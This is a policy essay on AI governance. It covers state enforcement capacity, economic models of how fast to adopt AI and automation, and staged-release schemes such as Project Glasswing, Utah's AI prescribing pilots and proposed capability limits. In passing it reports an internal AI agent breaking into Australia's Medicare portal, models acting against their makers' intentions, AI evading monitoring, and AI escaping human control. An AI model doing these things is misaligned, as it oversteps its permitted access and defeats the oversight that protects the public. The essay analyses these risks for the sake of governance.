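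Faster analysis helps only if officials act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) reviews earlier research and likewise concludes that agencies benefit from AI only when they reorganise their work around it.

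Automation can also steer enforcement towards the easiest targets. The American tax authority uses simple software to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, because the software can handle their returns. It therefore audits them at a high rate, which disproportionately affects Black single mothers. Bullock and colleagues think more capable AI could reduce this disparity by examining the complicated returns of the rich. Politicians would still have to want the authority to audit wealthy people.

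Some governments hope to use AI to replace staff rather than help them. In March 2025, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, set the principle that no civil servant should spend substantial time on a task that AI can do better and faster to the same standard. The same week, his technology secretary said that the number of civil servants would fall. In *Government is a messy job*, Monge (2026) quotes Starmer's principle and objects that jobs are different from tasks, since officials also settle conflicts between interests and answer for their decisions.

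The Trump administration has cut the US federal workforce while pursuing ambitious deregulation. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. According to GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), experts warned that using AI to cut regulations could expose agencies to greater legal risk. An agency that loses its experts may also have nobody left to notice the model's errors.

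### Caputo and Broughel on better tools

Caputo thinks AI could resolve a problem that began in 1887, when Congress created a commission of experts to regulate the railways. Agencies need expertise to govern complex technologies, but judges, legislators and voters struggle to understand what the experts are doing. Courts have responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons. Over time these requirements have made government slower without making it much easier to understand.

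AI might make an agency's work easier to understand. A judge could use it to identify the assumptions a rule depends on and test them against thousands of pages of evidence. Caputo proposes a file for each AI system an agency uses, recording its purpose, testing and versions. An agency would have to go through a new public process if an update effectively changed a rule, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard.

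Caputo argued in a related essay that bureaucracy would survive powerful AI and might grow. Broughel objects that Caputo considers what agencies can do but not what their officials want. An agency's published reasons may not be its real ones, in which case AI would help it write a more convincing justification for a decision it had already made, and government would become busier but no more effective. In a response, Caputo accepts that incentives matter and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He adds that Congress, the courts and the public could use AI to examine agencies, which would give officials a reason to behave better.

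The case of the steamboat inspectors of 1838 supports Broughel, because their income depended on the owners whose boilers they inspected, and a better instrument would not have changed that. British factory inspection supports Caputo, since enforcement improved as inspectors gained staff, better legal tools and reliable proof of children's ages. Caputo's answer to Broughel works best when the evidence is in the files, because an AI model can find a contradiction in an agency's records but not a motive that nobody wrote down.

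### Capacity for repression

A government can also use AI to watch and control its people. Close surveillance used to need an enormous staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16.4 million, or

16,400,000 / 91,000 ≈ 180

people per employee, and it relied on well over 100,000 informers as well. AI that reads messages and recognises faces could do much of this work with far fewer people.

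Staff can also refuse to carry out repression. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, East German commanders let about 70,000 demonstrators march instead of using force. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that soldiers and civil servants restrain a president because they have their own values, a duty to obey the law and less legal protection than the president if they break it. Replacing them with AI could remove this restraint, because an automated force would do whatever its designers and operators had set it up to do.

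*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have had to serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes. A government that raised most of its money by taxing AI companies' profits would have less reason to serve them. Oil states are a rough comparison, since many tax their people lightly and give them little say. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

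In the United States, some of the human checks are already weakening. Caputo describes *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June 2026 Supreme Court decision that ended a ninety-year-old precedent allowing Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal by the president. The administration has also made it easier to dismiss some career officials. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* presents DOGE's plans for AI as mainly a way to consolidate power, but adds that a different administration could use the same technology for the public's benefit.

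Georgetown Law's *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) proposes an Office of Government Integrity to detect and disclose misuse of the government's technology and data. After *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the head of such an office if it were in the executive branch. Congress could avoid this by placing the office in the legislative branch, like the Government Accountability Office.

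## Economic models of how fast to adopt

A late response by the state does not by itself justify slowing a technology, because people who wait go without its benefits. Economists have recently used models to compare these lost benefits with the damage from adopting too soon, and to identify conditions under which slower adoption leaves people better off.

### A break-even calculation

An illustrative example with invented numbers shows what has to go into the calculation. Suppose a technology brings benefits of B = $10 billion a year. It also does h = $6 billion of harm a year until the state can enforce rules, which will take D = 5 years. Starting to use it before then carries a chance p of irreversible damage worth L = $400 billion. Once enforcement begins, it prevents both kinds of harm and leaves the benefits intact. Compared with waiting for enforcement, starting now is worth

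(B − h) × D − p × L = (10 − 6) × 5 − 400p = 20 − 400p

billion dollars. This is zero when

p = 20 / 400 = 5%.

If the chance of irreversible damage is below 5%, people should adopt the technology at once, even though the rules will come five years late. At 3%, adopting now is worth $8 billion more than waiting.

Now suppose the government hires inspectors early and can enforce the rules after two years. The break-even chance falls to

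(10 − 6) × 2 / 400 = 2%,

so at the same 3% risk it becomes better to wait. A shorter wait costs less, and a smaller risk is enough to justify it.

This assumes that the danger comes from starting without rules and does not depend on how long the gap lasts. If the danger instead builds up with each year of unregulated use, the break-even risk is 4 / 400 = 1% a year, and building capacity sooner does not change it. Doing so sooner still prevents 3 × 6 = $18 billion of harm if people start now, and brings forward 3 × 10 = $30 billion of benefits if they wait.

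The example also assumes that the government can prepare while everyone waits, which it could not have done for asbestos.

### Irreversible damage and learning

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns over time how dangerous a new technology is. Each sector of the economy uses either an old technology of quality Q_O or a new one of quality Q_N. These improve at yearly rates g_O and g_N, with g_N higher. People initially believe that the new technology will cause a disaster with probability μ. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ a year. It then does yearly damage of δ × Q_N in every sector using the new technology, and with probability η a sector cannot switch back to the old one.

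When the damage is at least as large as the new technology's output, a sector should adopt only if

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)].

α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The term in brackets is what the sector would then lose, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any damage beyond what the new one produces.

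μ falls with each year that passes without a disaster, so more sectors pass the test. Acemoglu and Lensman start μ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and set λ at 5%. By Bayes' rule, μ then falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster.

Faster improvement makes a new technology more attractive, but it also makes a disaster worse, because people can do more damage by misusing a more capable technology. At a discount rate of 4%, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year has a present value of 1 / 0.014 ≈ $71. If it grows by 3.8% a year, the present value is 1 / 0.002 = $500. A few years' delay matters less when growth is faster, because most of the benefit then lies far in the future.

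Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of sectors could not switch back to the old technology, that damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and that the old technology improves by 2% a year. Adoption should then take about 40 years to complete if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. The extra delay applies mainly to the more dangerous sectors. Solving the model's adoption condition with these numbers implies that the safest sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology after about 9 years and the slower-improving one after about 18.

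These long waits depend heavily on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so that people lose little by waiting. In the safest sector, where damage would only cancel out the new technology's output, it would be worth adopting immediately if it were already better by more than

μλη / (ρ − g_O) = 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.02 = 25%.

The result for the faster technology is also fragile because 3.8% is close to the discount rate. At 4% or more, future benefits become infinite and the model gives no answer. If damage is smaller than the technology's output, the main result reverses, and a technology that improves faster should be adopted faster.

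In this model, private firms would adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI-written disinformation that harms everyone else, and a uniform tax would not make it wait longer than a firm with a harmless use. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing sectors at different rates, or banning the most dangerous uses until a set date while allowing others. They consider the EU's AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, a similar approach.

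The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed however few people use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows that the advice can reverse without this assumption. If regulators learn about harms only from real use, faster adoption brings the benefits and the knowledge sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger when people can undo it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, lists misinformation, disruption to education and worker replacement as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory.

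Past technologies partly support each side. Biologists tested the dangers of recombinant DNA in a few laboratories, but nobody could have measured Facebook's effect on students before students used it. But economists could measure this effect well only because some colleges got Facebook later than others. Learning from use is therefore a reason to let some people start early, but a weaker reason for everyone to start at once.

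### Workers who need time to move

Slower adoption can also help when the harm is temporary. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models jobs as islands, with workers moving between them at a limited rate. When a new machine can do the work on some islands, wages there fall as the machine gets cheaper. Everyone earns more in the long run, but workers who have not yet moved are worse off for years.

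The model's best tax on the machine in a given year is

τ = the sum, over all groups of workers, of (W / M) × (v − 1) × e.

W is a group's total wages, M is total spending on the machine, and v is how much an extra dollar is worth to the group compared with its worth to the average person. The percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the machine rises by 1% is e. As workers leave the affected jobs, W shrinks and the tax falls to zero.

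A small tax is worthwhile because it immediately raises wages for the workers who have not yet moved and reduces output only slightly. Output falls little because firms give up the machines that were barely worth using.

Lehr and Restrepo apply the formula to the automation of routine American jobs, such as clerical and factory work, from the mid-1980s. People in those jobs in 1985 had 16% lower wage growth by 2007 than similar workers elsewhere. The model reproduces this when only 2.7% of these workers move to other jobs each year, so about three quarters of those who did not retire would still be in the same jobs ten years later. The best tax on automation is then 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, and it falls to 1% by 2020 in the version where it fades fastest. The tax raises the welfare of disrupted workers by 2 to 4 percentage points and lowers that of other workers by 1 to 2 points.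 If workers can save, the best policy holds back automation almost completely for the first few years so that they can prepare.

This argument depends on caring about who gains and loses. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) find a reason for taxing automation even if the government has no interest in equality. A displaced worker expects to earn more after retraining and would like to borrow until then, but lenders refuse. Suppose she spends $40,000 a year now and will spend $50,000 later. Under a standard assumption about how people value money, an extra dollar is worth 50 / 40 = 1.25 times as much to her now as later. A firm deciding when to automate uses the market interest rate, which reflects people who are not short of cash, so it ignores how badly she needs the income now.

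Reducing automation can help displaced workers without hurting anyone else if

the sum, over the years until workers stop moving, of d × (u_A − u_N) × I > 0.

In each year, I is the income displaced workers gain from less automation, and d is that year's discount factor. For displaced workers, u_A is the value of an extra dollar that year relative to one at the end of the transition, and u_N is the same ratio for other workers. If displaced workers could borrow freely, the two ratios would be equal, the sum would be zero, and this reason for a tax would disappear.

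To leave other workers no worse off, the government would also have to slow the movement of displaced workers into their occupations. Beraja and Zorzi leave out that unusual policy when they calibrate the model, so other workers lose a little. The best tax starts at about 5%, rises to 6.5% or 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years instead of 16 to get halfway to its final level.

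| Group | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated jobs | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Society as a whole | +0.20% |

Neither model fits the current evidence on AI and jobs very well. In both, new workers can go straight into jobs that machines have not disrupted, so established workers bear the loss, much as telephone operators did. But AI seems to harm mainly people looking for a first job. Beraja and Zorzi also note that language AI tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily than cashiers or drivers. The borrowing problem could still apply to AI, since a graduate with no job may have neither savings nor credit. Even so, the calibrated taxes are not a reliable guide to the right rates for AI.

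Taxing the use of a machine also has different effects from slowing its invention. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, halving the rate at which the technology improves lowers welfare by 0.42% in the case of automation and 0.05% in a similar case involving Chinese imports. Slower invention protects the same workers, but it makes every machine that firms use less productive and gives the government no tax revenue to share out. Their results therefore support a temporary tax on automation but not a pause in research. A pause would need a different justification, such as a danger from developing the technology.

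### When the transition speeds up

The case for slow adoption is stronger if helping each displaced worker costs more when many lose their jobs at once. Suppose 100,000 workers need retraining and programs can take 12,000 a year. If the job losses are spread evenly over ten years, no queue forms. If they all happen within three years, 64,000 people are still waiting at the end of that period, and the last of them will wait more than another five years.

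*Too fast to adjust* (2026) models how the speed of AI adoption affects displaced workers. In its faster scenario, adoption goes from 10% to 90% of its final level in 4.4 years, 70% less time than in the slower one. The queue for retraining is longer as a result, and more displaced workers leave the labour force for good. But if retraining places are scarce enough, many workers leave even when adoption is slow, so faster adoption does less additional damage. Slowing a technology may therefore help least where the state has the least capacity to retrain people.

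Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider a much faster transition, in which AI improves the research that produces the next AI. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. By their rough estimate, each one-point rise in an index of AI capability would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity after the index had risen 16 points, which implies

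ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9% a point.

That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high. They also say the return for each point has been rising, so a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future.

They consider it plausible that the costs of a transition rise with its speed, and cite some economists' argument that this happened with Chinese imports. They also expect that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might fall behind. Their model does not include transition costs, so these are judgments rather than results. Beraja and Zorzi offer some support. They found larger gains from slowing automation when the wage gap between occupations opened faster than it did in the American data. Besley and Persson's model, in which building state capacity quickly costs more, is also consistent with this view.

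### Lost benefits and unwilling rivals

Critics of slowing AI emphasise what people would lose. The Miami Herald editorial *Taxing artificial intelligence would be a big mistake* describes AI's potential to raise productivity as enormous precisely because AI threatens great disruption. All three models already count lost output as a cost, so the objection does not refute them, but larger benefits could change their results. If the technology in the invented example were worth $14 billion a year instead of $10 billion, the break-even risk over five years would double to 10%. The 0.20% gain in Beraja and Zorzi's model is also small enough that a moderate underestimate of the benefits could eliminate it.

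The models also leave out rivals who refuse to slow down. If other countries go ahead and waiting at home removes only half of the irreversible risk, the break-even chance in the original example rises to

20 / (0.5 × 400) = 10%.

For job losses, the problem depends on whether the work can be moved abroad. A company may be able to avoid a tax on automation by moving its phone support to a country without one, but a shop cannot move its checkouts abroad.

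A gradual plan can also fail for domestic political reasons. In 1990 Colombia's government planned to open the country to trade in stages, but it cut effective tariffs by 37.5% within two years because it feared that firms would not believe a slow reform and that opponents might stop it. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that under the best policy, tariffs in 2000 would still have been a quarter of their original level. The rapid cut would have been right only if 20% of workers had changed jobs each year, rather than the 3% that the evidence suggests. But they assume that a slower reform would have survived politically for ten years. A temporary tax on AI carries the opposite risk, because the firms and workers it protects may lobby to keep it.

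### What regulators would need to know

Regulators would need to know a great deal to use any of these formulas. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge huge uncertainty about the values in their model. If officials in the invented example knew only that the risk was between 1% and 10%, starting now could be anywhere from $16 billion better than waiting to $20 billion worse. Regulators might also sort uses wrongly, as the European Commission did in 2021 when its proposal for the AI Act did not anticipate general-purpose models.

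It is also hard to decide what to tax. Nevada has an excise tax on transport companies that use driverless vehicles, and the Swiss canton of Geneva has considered one on automated checkouts. It is much harder to determine which office software replaces workers and which helps them. Beraja and Zorzi suggest that governments could temporarily reduce existing subsidies for automation, as South Korea did, instead of introducing a new tax. That requires less information about individual machines, because the government already has to decide which investments qualify for the subsidy.

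Another option is liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it occurs. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that this works better than advance restrictions in many situations. Courts do not have to predict which uses will be harmful, although they must establish who caused the harm. Liability is less effective when the damage is irreversible or exceeds what the company can pay.

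*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, argues that uncertainty is a reason to build the government's capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about the technology. The invented example partly supports this. Having enforcement ready three years sooner was worth at least $18 billion whichever choice people made, so the government could justify paying for it without knowing the risk, but it would still have to know roughly what kind of enforcement the technology would need.

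### Relief instead of delay

Better relief might protect displaced workers without delaying the gains from automation for anyone. Lehr and Restrepo accept that if the government could pay exactly the people who lost out, there would be no reason to tax the machines. In practice, identifying them is expensive, as Trade Adjustment Assistance showed. General income support also reaches people who lost income for other reasons, and it can weaken the incentive to work. When they include roughly the support that the American tax and benefit system already provides, they still find that some tax on automation is best, but it is smaller and fades sooner.

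Beraja and Zorzi estimate that replacing their tax with wage supplements would take $19,116 for each worker in an automated job, or about $1.1 trillion in total. That is some 40 times the long-run value of the 2022 budget for Trade Adjustment Assistance. The total exaggerates the economic cost of relief because supplements move money from one person to another. That cost is the administration and any work or investment discouraged by the taxes that fund the supplements. The estimate does not separate it out.

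If relief can reach displaced workers at a moderate cost, the case for slowing automation on their behalf is weak. Relief helps much less with the kind of disaster in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because paying the victims would not let a sector stuck with the new technology return to the old one.

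## Proposals for ordering AI release and public preparation

An AI company can release a new model to everyone at once, give it to defenders first, or widen access in stages. A government can also forbid release until it is ready. These four approaches differ in who controls the timing and what evidence is required.

| Order | Who decides | What they have to measure | Delay it mainly shortens |
|---|---|---|---|
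| Release first, correct later | The developer | Harm in everyday use | Recognition |
| Defenders first | The developer, which chooses the defenders | Weaknesses repaired before attackers get similar models | Recognition |
| Stages tied to evidence | The developer, a regulator or both | Errors or dangerous abilities at each stage | Recognition and legislative |
| No release until public capacity exists | A legislature or regulator | Staff, testing methods, emergency plans and relief | Legislative and enforcement |

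The EU's AI Act also takes effect in stages, but by calendar date, whatever the evidence shows.

### Release first, correct later

Cars and Facebook both reached the public before anyone had measured their harms, and OpenAI has argued for releasing much of AI the same way. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company wants to learn about safety from experience with today's systems instead of planning for theoretical ones. The Decoder says this approach suits OpenAI's commercial strategy.

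The argument may be right even if it is convenient, because some harms appear only in real use. In Gans's model, faster adoption is better in such cases. But the approach works only if harm appears quickly, someone is looking for it, and the developer can undo the release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded the files.

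Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes them as useful but not definitive. For the worst dangers, the company promises in its *Preparedness Framework* not to deploy models that pass set thresholds in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement until it has built safeguards that are sufficient in its own judgment.

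Early release can shorten recognition delay, but it does nothing to speed up lawmaking or hire inspectors.

### Adaptation buffers

Giving defenders a head start makes sense if dangerous abilities eventually spread to everyone. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner explains why they probably will. Training the best model costs more each year, but matching any fixed level of ability soon becomes much cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good home computer in a couple of years. A government that wanted to keep a given ability from terrorists indefinitely would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

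Toner proposes using a period she calls the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and it ends when models with that ability are widely available.

Suppose, for example, that a company builds a model in January 2028 that could help a novice break into the control systems of power stations, and that free models catch up 18 months later. If the power companies need 24 months to replace their weak software, they will finish six months too late. There are two ways to find the missing time. Testers could forecast the danger six months before the model exists, or developers could delay the free versions by six months. Either makes the buffer

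18 + 6 = 24 months.

Toner supports both, if the limits on access are narrow and temporary. She suggests using the time, for example, to train the operators of critical infrastructure, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment, though she says she is not an expert in either field.

Toner also admits the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly improve the hacking ability of models people already have, and very fast progress could bring several threats at once. If progress doubled in speed, the 18 months would shrink to nine, but the power companies would still need 24. She is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

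In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling which systems exist and who has them becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. They sort adaptation measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects.

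These measures multiply one another's effects. As a rough illustration,

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage from each success.

Suppose criminals try to shut down hospital computers 1,000 times a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $500 million a year. If policing halves the number of attempts, better software halves the success rate, and good backups halve the cost of each success, the harm falls to an eighth, or $62.5 million, even though the criminals have the same AI. Police, software makers and hospitals can each start without waiting for the others.

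### Glasswing

Anthropic has run the largest trial of the defenders-first approach. It launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of this software.

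Checking the results soon became harder than finding them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. At that rate, the rest would take

(29,000 − 6,000) / 1,000 = 23 months

to review, even if the models found nothing new.

Repairs were slower still. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, analysed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. At the start of November it listed 37,966 findings. The review counted 217 that Anthropic had marked as fixed and 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers, so the fixed share of these was

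217 / (217 + 4,866) ≈ 4%.

In the eight weeks before that, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

The ledger probably undercounts the fixes. VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the review against Anthropic's data and concluded that part of the criticism rests on a misreading of that data. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Those fixes may be the programme's main achievement, but outsiders cannot count them.

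The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2% of the findings its reviewers checked were real. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received through Anthropic's newer scanning service. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. One carefully maintained project is a small sample, but each mistaken report takes up maintainers' time, much as AI-written complaints take up the courts' time.

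Findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November, which bears on the length of the buffer. VulnCheck attributes the rise to delay, since the more time passes, the more likely someone else is to find the same flaw. Some of the duplicates may come from late record-keeping, but if other people are finding the same flaws, attackers could too. So far attackers have used only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, which could mean that the early repairs worked or that most of the flaws were of little use to an attacker.

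Glasswing has shortened the delay in recognising software flaws, but finding them early helps much less without people to repair them. Todd reached a similar conclusion in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* in October, when Anthropic reorganised the programme into three levels of access. Governments or large software users could pay maintainers to make the repairs, which would probably improve security more than finding another 10,000 flaws.

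Anthropic also chose the first defenders. Choosing companies whose software billions of people use protects the most people per partner, but it leaves smaller competitors exposed for longer and gives the largest firms another advantage.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing release in stages. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments from a short list of topical products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

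The number of patients matters because rare errors need large samples. If the AI makes a serious error in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives the largest error rate that a clean record could plausibly hide:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3%

(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%.

Even if the first 100 patients had no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about three in every hundred. Ruling out an error that harms one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without one. These stages may be adequate for acne creams, which seldom do serious harm, but they would include far too few patients for heart medicine. The number of patients also measures only experience. For the stages to depend on evidence of safety, review would have to stay as strict whenever the error rate was above a set limit.

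Utah set the terms in a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). It relaxes specific rules for 12 months, only for the service Nolla proposed. Nolla must share data with the state or with state-vetted outside auditors, and its terms of service cannot disclaim liability for physical harm. Binding rules were therefore in place before the first patient used the service, and physicians were checking from the start. The state also hopes to learn which laws to change before it makes policy for everyone.

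Physicians have objected to this approach. An earlier pilot, which began in January, lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Officials replied the next day (Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026)). By October the state had added three more health pilots, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) complains that human review in such pilots becomes occasional instead of continuous.

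That complaint applies to any staged release, since the purpose is to reduce supervision as confidence grows. A more specific worry is who decides when to reduce it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists both protecting the public and fostering innovation among the office's aims. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role, and it failed to protect uranium miners. Utah's office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the profession, which is some protection, but the medical board could only advise.

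### Agreed capability limits

AI companies have proposed a much larger version of staged release for their most powerful models. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). To pass each one, a company would have to show adequate safeguards. The post does not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

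A limit on what companies build would apply before they use a model themselves, which release rules don't cover. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal system, so a ban on releasing it would not have prevented the break-in.

The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward a week earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge collection of writing. For each word, researchers record the probability p that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Then

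loss = the average of −ln p, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a loss of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, which is the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely words. Better models have lower loss and perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea, publishes Anthropic's own figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), summarises these drawbacks.

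One problem with a limit based on loss is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

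Companies could also manipulate the measure, at almost no cost, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is just as capable. If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their makers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

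Kaplan works for a competitor and the ability scores are Anthropic's own, but the comparison still damages the case for a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements, so he and Kaplan may disagree less than they appear to. Kaplan would add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as a model's performance.

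These measures are harder to fake than loss but harder for outsiders to check. Even METR, with its unusual access to Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to require such evaluators, risk assessments, audits and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

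Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm and that liability alone is not enough. But he objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), which encourages others to race. A voluntary agreement could shorten legislative delay, since companies can adopt a limit without waiting for a parliament, but it cannot shorten enforcement delay until someone has the power to inspect and punish those companies.

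### Waiting for public capacity

The strictest sequence puts the government in charge of AI releases and delays them until the government is ready. American drug law since 1938 has worked partly this way, and it kept most thalidomide out of the country. The FDA had a fairly narrow question to answer about each drug and already had inspectors.

Readiness is harder to define for a model that people can use for almost anything. Suppose that ten agencies each have an 80% chance of being ready by a given date, independently of one another. The chance that all ten are ready is only

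0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%,

so a rule that waits for all of them waits for the slowest. Experts want the EU's AI evaluation unit to grow from 36 people to 160 by 2030. If the law made release depend on that number, Europeans could wait four years for models that people elsewhere already had. The government would also be judging itself. Ministers who disliked AI could block it by never hiring the staff, and ministers under pressure from industry could declare themselves ready too early.

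Capacity is also hard to build without practice. Britain's factory inspectors learned about false age certificates and shifting relays of workers only after they began policing the mills. An inspectorate that had trained for years before any mill opened would probably have prepared for the wrong kinds of evasion. Utah gives a similar reason for its pilots. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants data on real use before the state makes policy.

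The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* emphasises how burdensome strict control would be. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military force. That system was somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is scarce and hard to make. Dangerous AI has no equally lasting bottleneck if the computing power it requires keeps falling.

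Gatekeeping also tends to favour large companies, because they can most easily afford tests, lawyers and delays. The English Crown accepted this when it gave the Stationers' Company a monopoly in return for policing the press. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* describes the same conflict in AI, rejecting both a world in which any malicious person can easily harm millions and one in which a single company or a small group of companies controls the economy.

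### Open models and foreign rivals

Any restriction on releasing a model is weaker if someone else offers a similar one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that as open models spread, the important question becomes how well people can protect and monitor the systems in use, and that focusing too much on restricting access could weaken American security. This is a good argument against relying on restrictions for long, but a weaker one against a short delay, which is all an adaptation buffer requires.

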